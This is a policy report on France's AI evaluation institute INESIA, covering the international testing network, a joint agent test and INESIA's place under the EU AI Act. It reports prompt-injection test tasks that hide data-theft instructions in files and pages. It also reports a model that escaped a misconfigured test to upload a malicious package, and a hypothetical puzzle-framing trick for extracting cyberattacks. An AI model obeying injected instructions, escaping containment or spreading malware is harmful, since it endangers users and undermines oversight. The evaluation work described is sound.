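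One of the three working tracks in San Francisco covered testing foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The European Commission said the track aimed for a shared understanding of how to evaluate them, leading eventually to "complementary testing" among the members. If one institute could rely on another's results, it would have more time for other work, which would help small institutes most.

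The members have since met alongside summits and research conferences in Paris, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. They run joint tests, compare methods and publish guidance, but the network cannot require developers to submit models or governments to act on the results.

In December 2025, after the San Diego meeting, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members wanted to focus on the science of measurement so that it could keep up with the technology. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

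The official explanation does not account for that omission, since a network of safety institutes could also concentrate on measurement. Politics is probably part of the reason. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The other nine members might not describe their aims that way, but they can still agree with CAISI on how to run a test. The new name also suits INESIA, which has "evaluation" in its own name, and it does not commit members to a view on which risks matter most.

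### What France's seat involves

The network lists its French member only as "France", but by mid-2026 it was presenting French work as INESIA's. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists six French contributors without their employers, so it is unclear how INESIA's four members shared the work.

The work is fairly modest. French staff translate test tasks, check the answers in French, propose changes to the method, attend meetings and help write guidance. They can do this without a contract with a developer, which matters because INESIA cannot sign one.

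### Three joint tests

The network began with a pilot in November 2024, which *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes as a proof of concept for international testing. France took part in the next two tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) lists France among the participants in a test of several languages, which the network presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Slides from Korea's AI safety institute name the models and test sets used in the pilot and the language test.

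| Test | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safety and cybersecurity tests, in ten languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Two models in each part, under code letters | Tasks that require tools, in nine languages for fraud and leaks |

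The pilot showed that the institutes could test one model in several languages, but that they first had to agree on a method. In the language test, they found that translations were imperfect, graders disagreed and automatic scoring had limits. One of the two models was Mistral Large, from the leading French developer, Mistral AI, so France has helped other governments test a French model. But the model was already public, so the network did not need special access to it.

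### The agent test and its French results

Most of the agent test was about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues gave each model 156 tasks per language, together with simulated tools such as email accounts and websites. The tasks fell into three groups:

- A malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- An ordinary user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The agent passed if the hidden instructions had no effect and it did not refuse the user's own request.
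- An ordinary user made a request that was risky or unclear, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

France supplied 13 of the fraud tasks, taken from AgentDojo, a public set of tests of how agents handle hidden instructions. Singapore ran the main test. Speakers of each language then read the agents' reasoning, actions and answers, and decided whether the agents had passed.

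Model A, a large model with closed weights (the numbers a model learns in training), passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B, a smaller model with open weights, passed 23%. The highest score in any language was 57% in the report's rounded overall figures, although the French team gives Model A's English score as 60%. Some scores had reached about 99% in the earlier language test, in which models only answered questions. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results suggest that a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so when it has tools.

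In French, the two models scored about the same on fraud (44% and 45%), but A was much better than B at protecting sensitive information (57% against 24%). Overall, A scored lower in French than in English, and B scored higher. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could explain the difference for A, but the difference for B is slightly too large.

Results from smaller groups of tasks need even more caution. The French team wrote that A seemed better at detecting hidden instructions in French, because it passed 92% of the relevant data-leak tasks in French and 84% in English. There were apparently only 25 such tasks, so the difference was two tasks. An agent could also pass without detecting anything, as some did by copying a hidden instruction as ordinary text.

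The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it could not operate a tool, just as it did if it leaked a password. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. A more capable model might therefore score higher without being more careful, or score lower because it could finish harmful tasks that current agents abandon halfway.

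The French team therefore advised evaluators to report each of the three groups separately and to write grading instructions for each.

### Models as graders

Human graders are slow, so Seah and colleagues also used two other models, C and D, to grade the agents. C's grades differed from the human grades in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and D's in 23% to 41%. In French, both models' grades differed less often on fraud (10% for C and 14% for D) than on sensitive information (20% and 34%).

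The automatic graders were usually too lenient. In one task a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both graders classed the request as harmless. In another, a grader detected that the agent had started to carry out a harmful request but still recorded an outright refusal.

The French team then tried to improve the grading. The original instructions required the grader to work out which of the three groups a task belonged to, although the testers already knew. The team removed that step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had worked. The answers help distinguish an agent that caused no harm because it refused from one that tried and failed. As a proof of concept, the team ran the full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself. This is the clearest public evidence that the French participants can run an agent test on their own, rather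 than only translate and grade one.

Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up personal data to fill in a false application for an American social security number, and added that users should run such simulations "responsibly and ethically". The evaluators found at least two such cases for A in English and five for B.

### The cybersecurity test

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity part of the agent test. The other two were the United Kingdom and Australia. Seah and colleagues credit Canada, Kenya and South Korea with helping to analyse the results, but do not mention France in this part. The omission is surprising because INESIA includes ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI may have had more urgent work, or may have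 preferred not to reveal its methods.

The three members gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. On 45 of the 79 easier challenges, one of the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what it could do. The fraud and leak results all came from a single run, so they may be similarly unstable.

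The other model used up its whole text allowance on 81% of the hard challenges it failed, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate. Repeating a test more than five times also did little to reduce the uncertainty. Findings like these can help an institute with a small budget avoid wasting computing power.

### The February 2026 statement

On 13 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the network published a statement on automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. The statement lists practices on which the members agree and questions they have not settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents it as the result of the San Diego meeting. The SGDSN published it in France under INESIA's name. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected much of the work of CAISI, the American centre,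 including draft guidance on automated tests.

The members developed the consensus into their first guidance on best practice, which they completed around the time of their 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for evaluators outside the AI companies. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for, then choose tests that fit.
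2. Keep the model's settings and the scoring rules comparable with those of other evaluations.
3. Improve the instructions and tools in stages, until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires. (Evaluators call this elicitation.)
4. Keep proper logs, and look for technical faults before believing a result.

Elicitation matters most when evaluators are testing whether a model could do something dangerous. If they give up after one clumsy prompt, they may conclude that the model cannot write an attack that a patient criminal could get it to write. Elicitation also makes results harder to compare, because one team may be better at it than another.

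Three members wrote papers on questions the statement left open. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods, except where details would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or defeat a model's safeguards. INESIA wrote about what evaluators should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited.

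INESIA advises evaluators to start from the decision that the test will inform. They should know who will make that decision and which results would change it. They should then begin with light tests, go deeper only where these reveal something, and state the limits of their work. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records, for example, might try 50 records before paying doctors to write 1,500. If the model left out ten allergies, the hospital could reject it without running the larger test.

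This is sensible advice from an institute with much less money than its British counterpart, but it works less well for rare and severe dangers. A light test can easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, so evaluators who wait for an early signal may never look for the worst problems. They have to justify deeper tests for these problems by how severe the harm could be.

### Partnerships with Britain and Chile

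INESIA's members also have ties outside the network. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* records a partnership with Inria, not INESIA, to advance AI safety research. The British body was still called the AI Safety Institute at the time, so the announcement predates mid-February 2025.

Chile is outside the network but has a joint AI centre with France, run by Inria's Chilean branch. Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) lists an AI evaluation and security project, in association with INESIA, among the centre's five priorities for 2025. The partners planned to develop methods, benchmarks and tools to test the reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency of AI systems. The announcement gave no budget for the project. Both partnerships are about research, and neither includes a commitment to give INESIA access to a company's models.

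### What each kind of access allows

An evaluator's conclusions depend on how much of a model a developer lets it examine.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Use the released product as any customer would | How it behaves with its safeguards on, at the time of the test |
| Privileged, before release | Test an unreleased model, sometimes with weaker safeguards | What it could do for someone who got past the safeguards, while the developer can still delay or change it |
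| Internal | Run the model themselves, study its internal activity and retrain it | Whether retraining brings out hidden abilities, and sometimes whether the model recognises a test |

If a model can complete 60% of a set of cyberattacks without safeguards, and its safeguards block 95% of the requests, an evaluator with public access will see it succeed 3% of the time. That figure shows how the product handles ordinary requests, but it would badly mislead a security agency, because an attacker who gets around the safeguards will have a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

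The American government has the second kind of access. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had already carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards. A company may still change a model between the test and its release, so evaluators need to confirm that their findings apply to the released version.

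If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and study its internals without needing the developer's permission. The downloaded copy does not change, and the developer cannot watch the tests or switch the model off. But publishing the weights does not reveal the training data, which an evaluator would need to rule out some kinds of bias or tampering.

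### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. The first partners were mainly American. The British AI Security Institute was also allowed to test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, but the EU was not.

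On 28 April a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission still had no access to Mythos. By 29 May neither ANSSI nor ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had published a position on the model, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had said it would give the EU its latest model, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*.

Anthropic then changed course. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be able to join Project Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* adds that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model.

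The American government intervened before ENISA could start. On 12 June, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the version for the general public). Nachez reported in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5* that Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Techzine.

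### The French reaction

France's AI and digital council, CIANum, responded within days. Its note, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), calls the suspension the arrival of the "kill switch", a foreign power's ability to turn off a digital service remotely. The council pointed out that hosting an American service in a French data centre would not prevent this. It wanted companies and administrations to reassess their dependence on such services, and France and Europe to build their own frontier models. Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) covered the note on 16 June, describing it as an alarm call.

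Strubel of ANSSI had also warned deputies in his April testimony that foreign governments could use export controls to cut off digital services. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said that such risks were not theoretical and that no purely technical measure would protect France.

In its note, the council found that France has very few jobs in designing or evaluating frontier models outside a few companies such as Mistral, which makes it hard to keep skilled people. Good evaluators will want to work where they can test the newest models, so INESIA's access to those models also affects its staffing. The council also feared that growing hostility to open models would make independent audits harder.

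It was sceptical about catastrophic risk, however. It described restricting the most advanced models to a few actors as a strategy of large technology companies, and said that scientists were far from agreeing on the danger. Such doubts are a reason to want independent testing. A French evaluator with access to Mythos could show whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities, and the government would need to know if the claims were accurate.

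French politicians were more concerned about using Mythos than about evaluating it. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned a parliamentary inquiry that letting the model scan the French army's code would create a dependence that would be nearly impossible to reverse. In The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he also claims that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, the deputy Patricia Lemoine asked the government on 23 June what position France was taking in the talks over ENISA's access, and what it would refuse to let the model examine.

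Mensch has a commercial interest, but his concern about military code is reasonable. It does not apply to an evaluation, because INESIA could test Mythos on software written for the purpose, with flaws its staff had planted, without showing the model any real French system.

### Access in September 2026

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman crediting "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. The AI Act empowers the Commission to demand access to such models, but this access followed months of talks.

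It was already out of date, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September. ENISA did not receive the new version, and neither did the British institute, according to an insider cited by Techzine. At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that a badly configured test had let Mythos 5 reach the open internet, where it tried to upload a malicious package to a public software library. Any French body that received such a model would need a properly sealed test environment.

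Later that month the White House asked some American laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to let the US government test new frontier models before sharing them with outside evaluators. In *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, Saillofest (2026) mentions the British institute as one of the evaluators that would have to wait. This was only a request, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill have good reason to comply. If they do, even the foreign institute with the best access may get a new model too late to influence its release.

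### What INESIA can test

As of early December 2026, no public agreement gives INESIA or any of its four members special access to any laboratory's models, including Mistral's. The SGDSN could have a confidential agreement, but the American, British and ENISA arrangements all became known, so a French one probably would have too. France's commitment at Bletchley to testing models before release has not led to any announced contract.

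The French state has contracts with Mistral. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* describes one with the armed forces, and a French and German plan to use AI from Mistral and the software company SAP in public administration. These deals supply AI for use, which does not automatically include access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. But the state has much more influence over Mistral than over Anthropic, and could ask for both as a condition of future purchases. INESIA could then check Mensch's claim that his models match Mythos at finding flaws.

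INESIA can examine open models as thoroughly as its budget allows, as the French team did in the agent test. It can test closed models such as Fable 5 as a customer, as long as the developer and the US government permit it. It has no known way to test a model like Mythos 5, or any leading American model before its release.

The network does not give INESIA access to unreleased models. None of its published joint tests is described as using one, and a member with privileged access cannot simply pass a company's model on to the others. The secure testing platform that the European Commission is building with ENISA and its own Joint Research Centre is a better prospect. The Commission expects it to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. INESIA would benefit if the Commission opened the platform to national institutes.

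The gap in access matters more to the SGDSN than to, say, a hospital. Public access is enough for most of what a hospital needs to know about how a product on sale handles its patients' records. The SGDSN needs to know what the next model could help an attacker do, preferably before the attacker has it, and for that France still relies largely on what American companies publish and what its allies choose to share.

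## What INESIA does for the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, certain authorities can require any company that sells an AI product in the European Union to provide information about it, and sometimes access to it. INESIA only supports these authorities, so its role depends on their powers and on whether they ask for its help.

### Models, systems and their supervisors

The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks, and an AI system, a product such as a recruitment tool that may use one. It covers companies inside and outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, confirms. Three kinds of body check compliance:

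- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Those with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, carry extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
- National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market. They can demand documents and data, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines.
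- Notified bodies are independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale, at the developer's expense.

High-risk systems include those for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and biometrics. AI that protects people's safety in some regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk. Most developers of systems for the listed uses check their own compliance, and among these systems only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body.

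The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, the courts and systems that financial institutions provide. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

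A French authority would therefore supervise a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on Google's model, while the AI Office would supervise one that Google itself builds on the same model. In both cases, national authorities still supervise employers who use the tool.

### The timetable after the 2026 postponement

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
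| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers; most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
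| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. A developer that already sells a high-risk system when its rules start to apply can keep selling the same type without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

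INESIA's members have another year to prepare tests for recruitment tools. But companies have an incentive to launch these tools before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible.

### Who would apply the Act in France

France plans to divide market surveillance among more than a dozen authorities. The DGCCRF and DGE (2025) published the scheme in September 2025. (The DGCCRF is the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer protection and fraud control.) Its main assignments are:

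| Use of AI | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, employment, education, policing and border control | CNIL, the data protection authority |
| Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Credit and insurance decisions by financial institutions | ACPR, the supervisor of banks and insurers |
| Other access to essential services, including public benefits | CNIL |
| Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials in two ministries |
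| Elections and other democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator |
| Justice | The three highest courts for systems that courts use, CNIL for the rest |
| Medical devices | ANSM, the medicines agency, and DGCCRF |

According to the legal news site Mondaq, the DGCCRF would coordinate daily work and serve as the single point of contact, while the DGE would handle strategy. *EU AI Act Implementation*, a legal commentary, adds that the DGE would represent France on the AI Board, where member states advise the Commission and coordinate their authorities. The DGE also co-directs INESIA. ANSSI and PEReN would provide shared technical expertise to all the authorities.

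The authorities will need this help. CNIL would have the largest share of the high-risk uses, but its AI service has only seven people: two with doctorates in AI, one with a doctorate in cognitive science, two AI engineers and two lawyers. Its head described the team at a meeting for banks and insurers on 1 July 2026 (slides in ACPR, *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier*, 2026). PEReN is also small and already serves other regulators. *L’entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), a Senate report on AI in business, calls French regulation of AI "particularly complex".

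### The missing French law

Parliament had still not given these authorities their powers in early December 2026, 16 months after the Act's deadline for naming them. In November 2025 the government had tabled a bill covering many areas of European law, including energy, farming and banking. Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* describes the bill as particularly long, with 70 articles. The article on AI confirmed that AI systems were subject to the Act but did not name the authorities. According to Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), the government was to name them in a later amendment, and the senators insisted on debating that choice in the full chamber.

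In July the ACPR still described its role as an assumption, subject to Parliament's approval. On 3 December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that the bill had not passed and that the government had tabled a new 52-article bill that also deals with the AI Act.

Other countries had trouble with the deadline too. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Germany suggested extending it, or delaying legal action against countries that missed it, and that Ireland asked for further discussion of the idea. The final regulation left the deadline unchanged, so the Commission could bring a case against France.

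Companies' duties still apply during the delay. CNIL can still enforce data protection law, and the ACPR believes financial rules already allow it to examine many AI systems. But neither can impose fines under the AI Act until Parliament acts. The new bans on sexual images took effect on 2 December. In July, CNIL's slides still had a question mark next to Arcom as the authority responsible for these bans.

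### INESIA's legal position

INESIA has no role of its own under the Act, which does not name any national evaluation institute. The French scheme names ANSSI and PEReN as the bodies it relies on. Glacis, a vendor that publishes a guide to the Act in France, also concludes that INESIA is not a market surveillance authority. INESIA cannot demand a company's documents, order a system off the market or impose a fine, and a company can ignore its requests without breaking any rule.

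INESIA cannot become a regulator without officials of its own and a law that gives it powers. Its lack of legal personality is not an obstacle, since the DGCCRF is a regulator and has none either.

In its July slides, the ACPR names INESIA only as outside support. It lists PEReN and ANSSI under shared technical skills, and Inria and INESIA under research institutes. At least one future authority therefore expects research from INESIA and direct technical help from two of its members, PEReN and ANSSI.

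Jean-Michel Loubes, a research director at Inria, spoke at the same meeting in his role as INESIA's scientific director, which does not give him authority over the members' staff. He described three research areas that closely match INESIA's three missions. The aim is to turn French research into tools, test protocols and a platform that both authorities and companies can use directly. Shared tools would let companies find faults before a regulator does, but a company could also adjust its product to pass the known test. INESIA would do better to publish its methods and keep some of the test data for the authorities.

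### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model. Some press reports on the dispute over Mythos cited Article 55 instead, but that article covers the duties of companies that develop models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them fail, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

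Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a company's model either when the company's information is not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can then request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

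This could give evaluators much more access than the public has. But the Commission generally cannot demand access to a model that a company is still testing internally or sells only outside Europe. ENISA tested Mythos 5 after months of talks with Anthropic, so those tests are weak evidence of how well a formal demand would work.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have the right expertise, be independent of every AI developer, and work accurately and objectively. Staff of a national institute could meet these conditions. INESIA could not sign a contract, so the Commission would have to appoint individuals, or perhaps Inria, LNE or a French state service. The Act leaves the selection details to further rules.

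Inria's researchers would be the easiest to appoint if they had no ties to a developer. LNE would have to show that its income from AI companies did not compromise its independence. An American developer might also object to any expert from INESIA, because the DGE helps the developer's French competitors. The Commission could reduce that problem by choosing experts from several countries.

A similar rule lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for the AI systems it directly supervises, as well as staff from national authorities if those authorities agree. CNIL could lend its staff once it is named as one of these authorities, whereas Inria or LNE would probably have to work as outside experts.

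### Standards, test facilities and sandboxes

INESIA's members can also influence how companies apply the Act without taking part in an investigation, most importantly through harmonised standards. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The ACPR was still waiting for the standards in July 2026.

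The wording of standards matters because the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Standards can specify how to measure accuracy and what a company must report. Article 15 also asks the Commission to encourage such measurement methods together with metrology organisations such as LNE. A good method in a standard could affect thousands of products that no French authority would have time to test. But companies also help draft standards, and they have more staff to send to the meetings.

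The Act also provides for EU testing support structures, which the Commission designates to test AI for market surveillance authorities and give independent technical advice. LNE is a plausible candidate. Designation would let authorities in other countries use its expertise but would add to its workload.

Regulatory sandboxes would let INESIA's members examine new products before they go on sale. LNE could measure a system's errors there while ANSSI tried to manipulate it. The developer would have a good reason to cooperate, since it could fix the faults before launch. The AI Office may also open a European sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

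### LNE as a notified body

LNE could apply to become a notified body under the Act, but INESIA could not because it lacks the legal personality that a notified body must have. LNE already has experience of this kind of work through its subsidiary GMED, which certifies medical devices under European law. The European Union lets bodies that already assess regulated products also check the AI in those products under certain conditions, but the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

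Work could also come from the Commission. If a biometric system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Commission must entrust the tests to a notified body, which the developer pays directly.

LNE would then have several roles that could conflict. It might help write a test method through INESIA, certify a product using that method for a fee, and later advise CNIL on a complaint about the same product. If LNE found a serious fault at that point, it would also be admitting its certificate had been wrong.

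Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developers it assesses and of their competitors, and bars its staff from helping to design the systems. The body must also avoid other work that could compromise its judgment, particularly consultancy, so it may test a product it certifies but may not advise the company on how to pass. This could restrict one of LNE's plans, since its 2024 agreement with Inria included tests and facilities to help companies with systems covered by the Act.

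The Act does not directly address INESIA's case, so the members should add their own rule. If LNE or GMED has certified a system, another member should test it for the regulator, and LNE should not help prepare the advice. CNIL needs a similar separation between its own teams because it would both supervise biometric systems intended for the police and immigration services and act as the notified body for them.

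### A complaint about a CV-screening tool

Suppose that a French start-up launches a tool in January 2028 that reads CVs and selects applicants for interview. It uses a language model from another company. A woman who has been rejected by several employers suspects that the tool favours men. Her complaint might go through these steps:

1. **She complains to CNIL.** The French scheme makes CNIL responsible for AI in employment. She could also go to the Défenseur des droits, the public body that handles discrimination complaints.
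2. **CNIL checks that it is competent.** Filtering job applications is a high-risk use. The start-up did not make the underlying model, so the case belongs to CNIL and not to the AI Office. The tool went on sale after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply.
3. **CNIL demands the evidence.** It can obtain the start-up's technical documents and the data it used to train and test the tool. No notified body has examined the tool, because the developer checks its own compliance for this use.
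4. **CNIL asks for technical help.** PEReN could write software to send the tool thousands of CVs, Inria could choose the measure of bias, and LNE could check the uncertainty of the result. ANSSI would be useful if applicants were hiding instructions to the model in their CVs. CNIL could go through INESIA or contact the members directly.
5. **CNIL decides.** It can order the start-up to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine it. If the start-up had a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €300,000, or 3%.

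The Défenseur des droits could also request a test. Under Article 77, an authority that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise one if the documents are not enough to establish discrimination. This is probably the clearest opportunity for INESIA's members in the Act, though it does not mention them.

Testing would begin with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the tool selects only the man's CV 60 times and only the woman's 30 times. The formula for paired comparisons gives z = (60 − 30)/√90 ≈ 3.2, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

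A tool could pass this test and still treat women worse, for example by penalising career breaks. Removing names and sex from the CVs would not solve the problem. The ACPR gives an example from car insurance in which a model without any data on sex almost reconstructed it from about ten other variables. Investigators therefore also have to compare the results for real groups of applicants:

| | Men | Women |
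|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 240 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| All applicants selected | 300 (30%) | 250 (25%) |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 72% |

In this invented example, the tool meets only one of the three definitions of fairness that Loubes and the ACPR presented. Independence requires equal selection rates, and the tool fails it (30% against 25%). Separation requires equal error rates, and the tool passes. Sufficiency requires selected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and the tool fails it (80% against 72%). An imperfect tool cannot satisfy all three definitions when the proportion of qualified applicants differs between the groups.

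The figures also depend on who counts as qualified. If the start-up used employers' past decisions as the correct answers, the data may contain those employers' prejudices.

Loubes defined a disparity as a difference between groups, a bias as a departure from a relevant norm, and discrimination as a bias that is unacceptable in its context and in law. These definitions help to separate INESIA's work from CNIL's. INESIA's members can measure the disparity and explain what each definition implies, but CNIL has to choose the legal norm and decide whether the start-up broke it.

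He also warned that a language model can give a convincing reason for its answer without revealing how it reached that answer. CNIL should therefore not accept the tool's explanation as evidence. CNIL would need information from the company that made the model to study its internal workings. If CNIL could not get that information and needed it to finish the investigation, the AI Office could enforce CNIL's request.

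The same complaint would be much harder to pursue in December 2026. The high-risk rules would not yet apply, so CNIL would have to rely on data protection law. The applicant could sue for discrimination. Even in 2028, CNIL could not apply the high-risk rules to an older tool whose design had not changed significantly.

### A complaint about an American frontier model

Suppose an American company sells a frontier model in Europe. A French software company that uses it finds that the model writes working cyberattacks if a user presents the task as a puzzle.

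1. **The software company complains.** A company that builds products on a general-purpose model can complain directly to the AI Office. It might also warn ANSSI, whose staff could try to reproduce the attacks on test software. INESIA's other members could measure how often the trick works.
2. **France passes on its evidence.** No French authority can investigate the model itself. If the problem also affects the American company's own chatbot, a French market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office to act, through the DGCCRF. It must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for suspecting a breach.
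3. **The AI Office replies.** It has up to four months to tell France whether it will use its powers over the chatbot. It can question the company about the model at any time.
4. **The Commission evaluates the model.** If the company's answers are not enough, the AI Office consults the AI Board, where the DGE would speak for France. The Commission then requests access under Article 92 and may appoint experts, possibly from Inria or LNE.
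5. **The Commission decides.** It can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the company.

INESIA's members would be most useful before the formal evaluation. They can test the public version of a model as ordinary customers, and the AI Office would find it hard to ignore a failure that can be reproduced. Once the evaluation begins, France has no right to take part in it or to access the model itself.

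The process may also be too slow, since the company could replace the model before the AI Office replied to France. A serious cyberattack tool would need action within days, and ANSSI might do more good by warning the organisations at risk. An American export order like the one in June 2026 would be another obstacle, because the Commission can fine the company but cannot overrule the US government.

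### Does INESIA need powers of its own?

European law now leaves even less room for the statutory authority that Institut Montaigne proposed. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been solely responsible for most systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. A French authority could still supervise other systems, but it could not use the AI Act to demand a frontier model from an American company.

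The case for one national authority is stronger for ordinary AI systems. Article 70 allows a country to name a single market surveillance authority. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, argued for this after counting ten authorities in its government's bill. A single body would be easier for companies and complainants to find, and its engineers could move between recruitment tools and credit scoring. But it would need expertise in employment law, banking, medicine and policing, which France's existing regulators already have. Those regulators would still have to apply their own rules to the same products.

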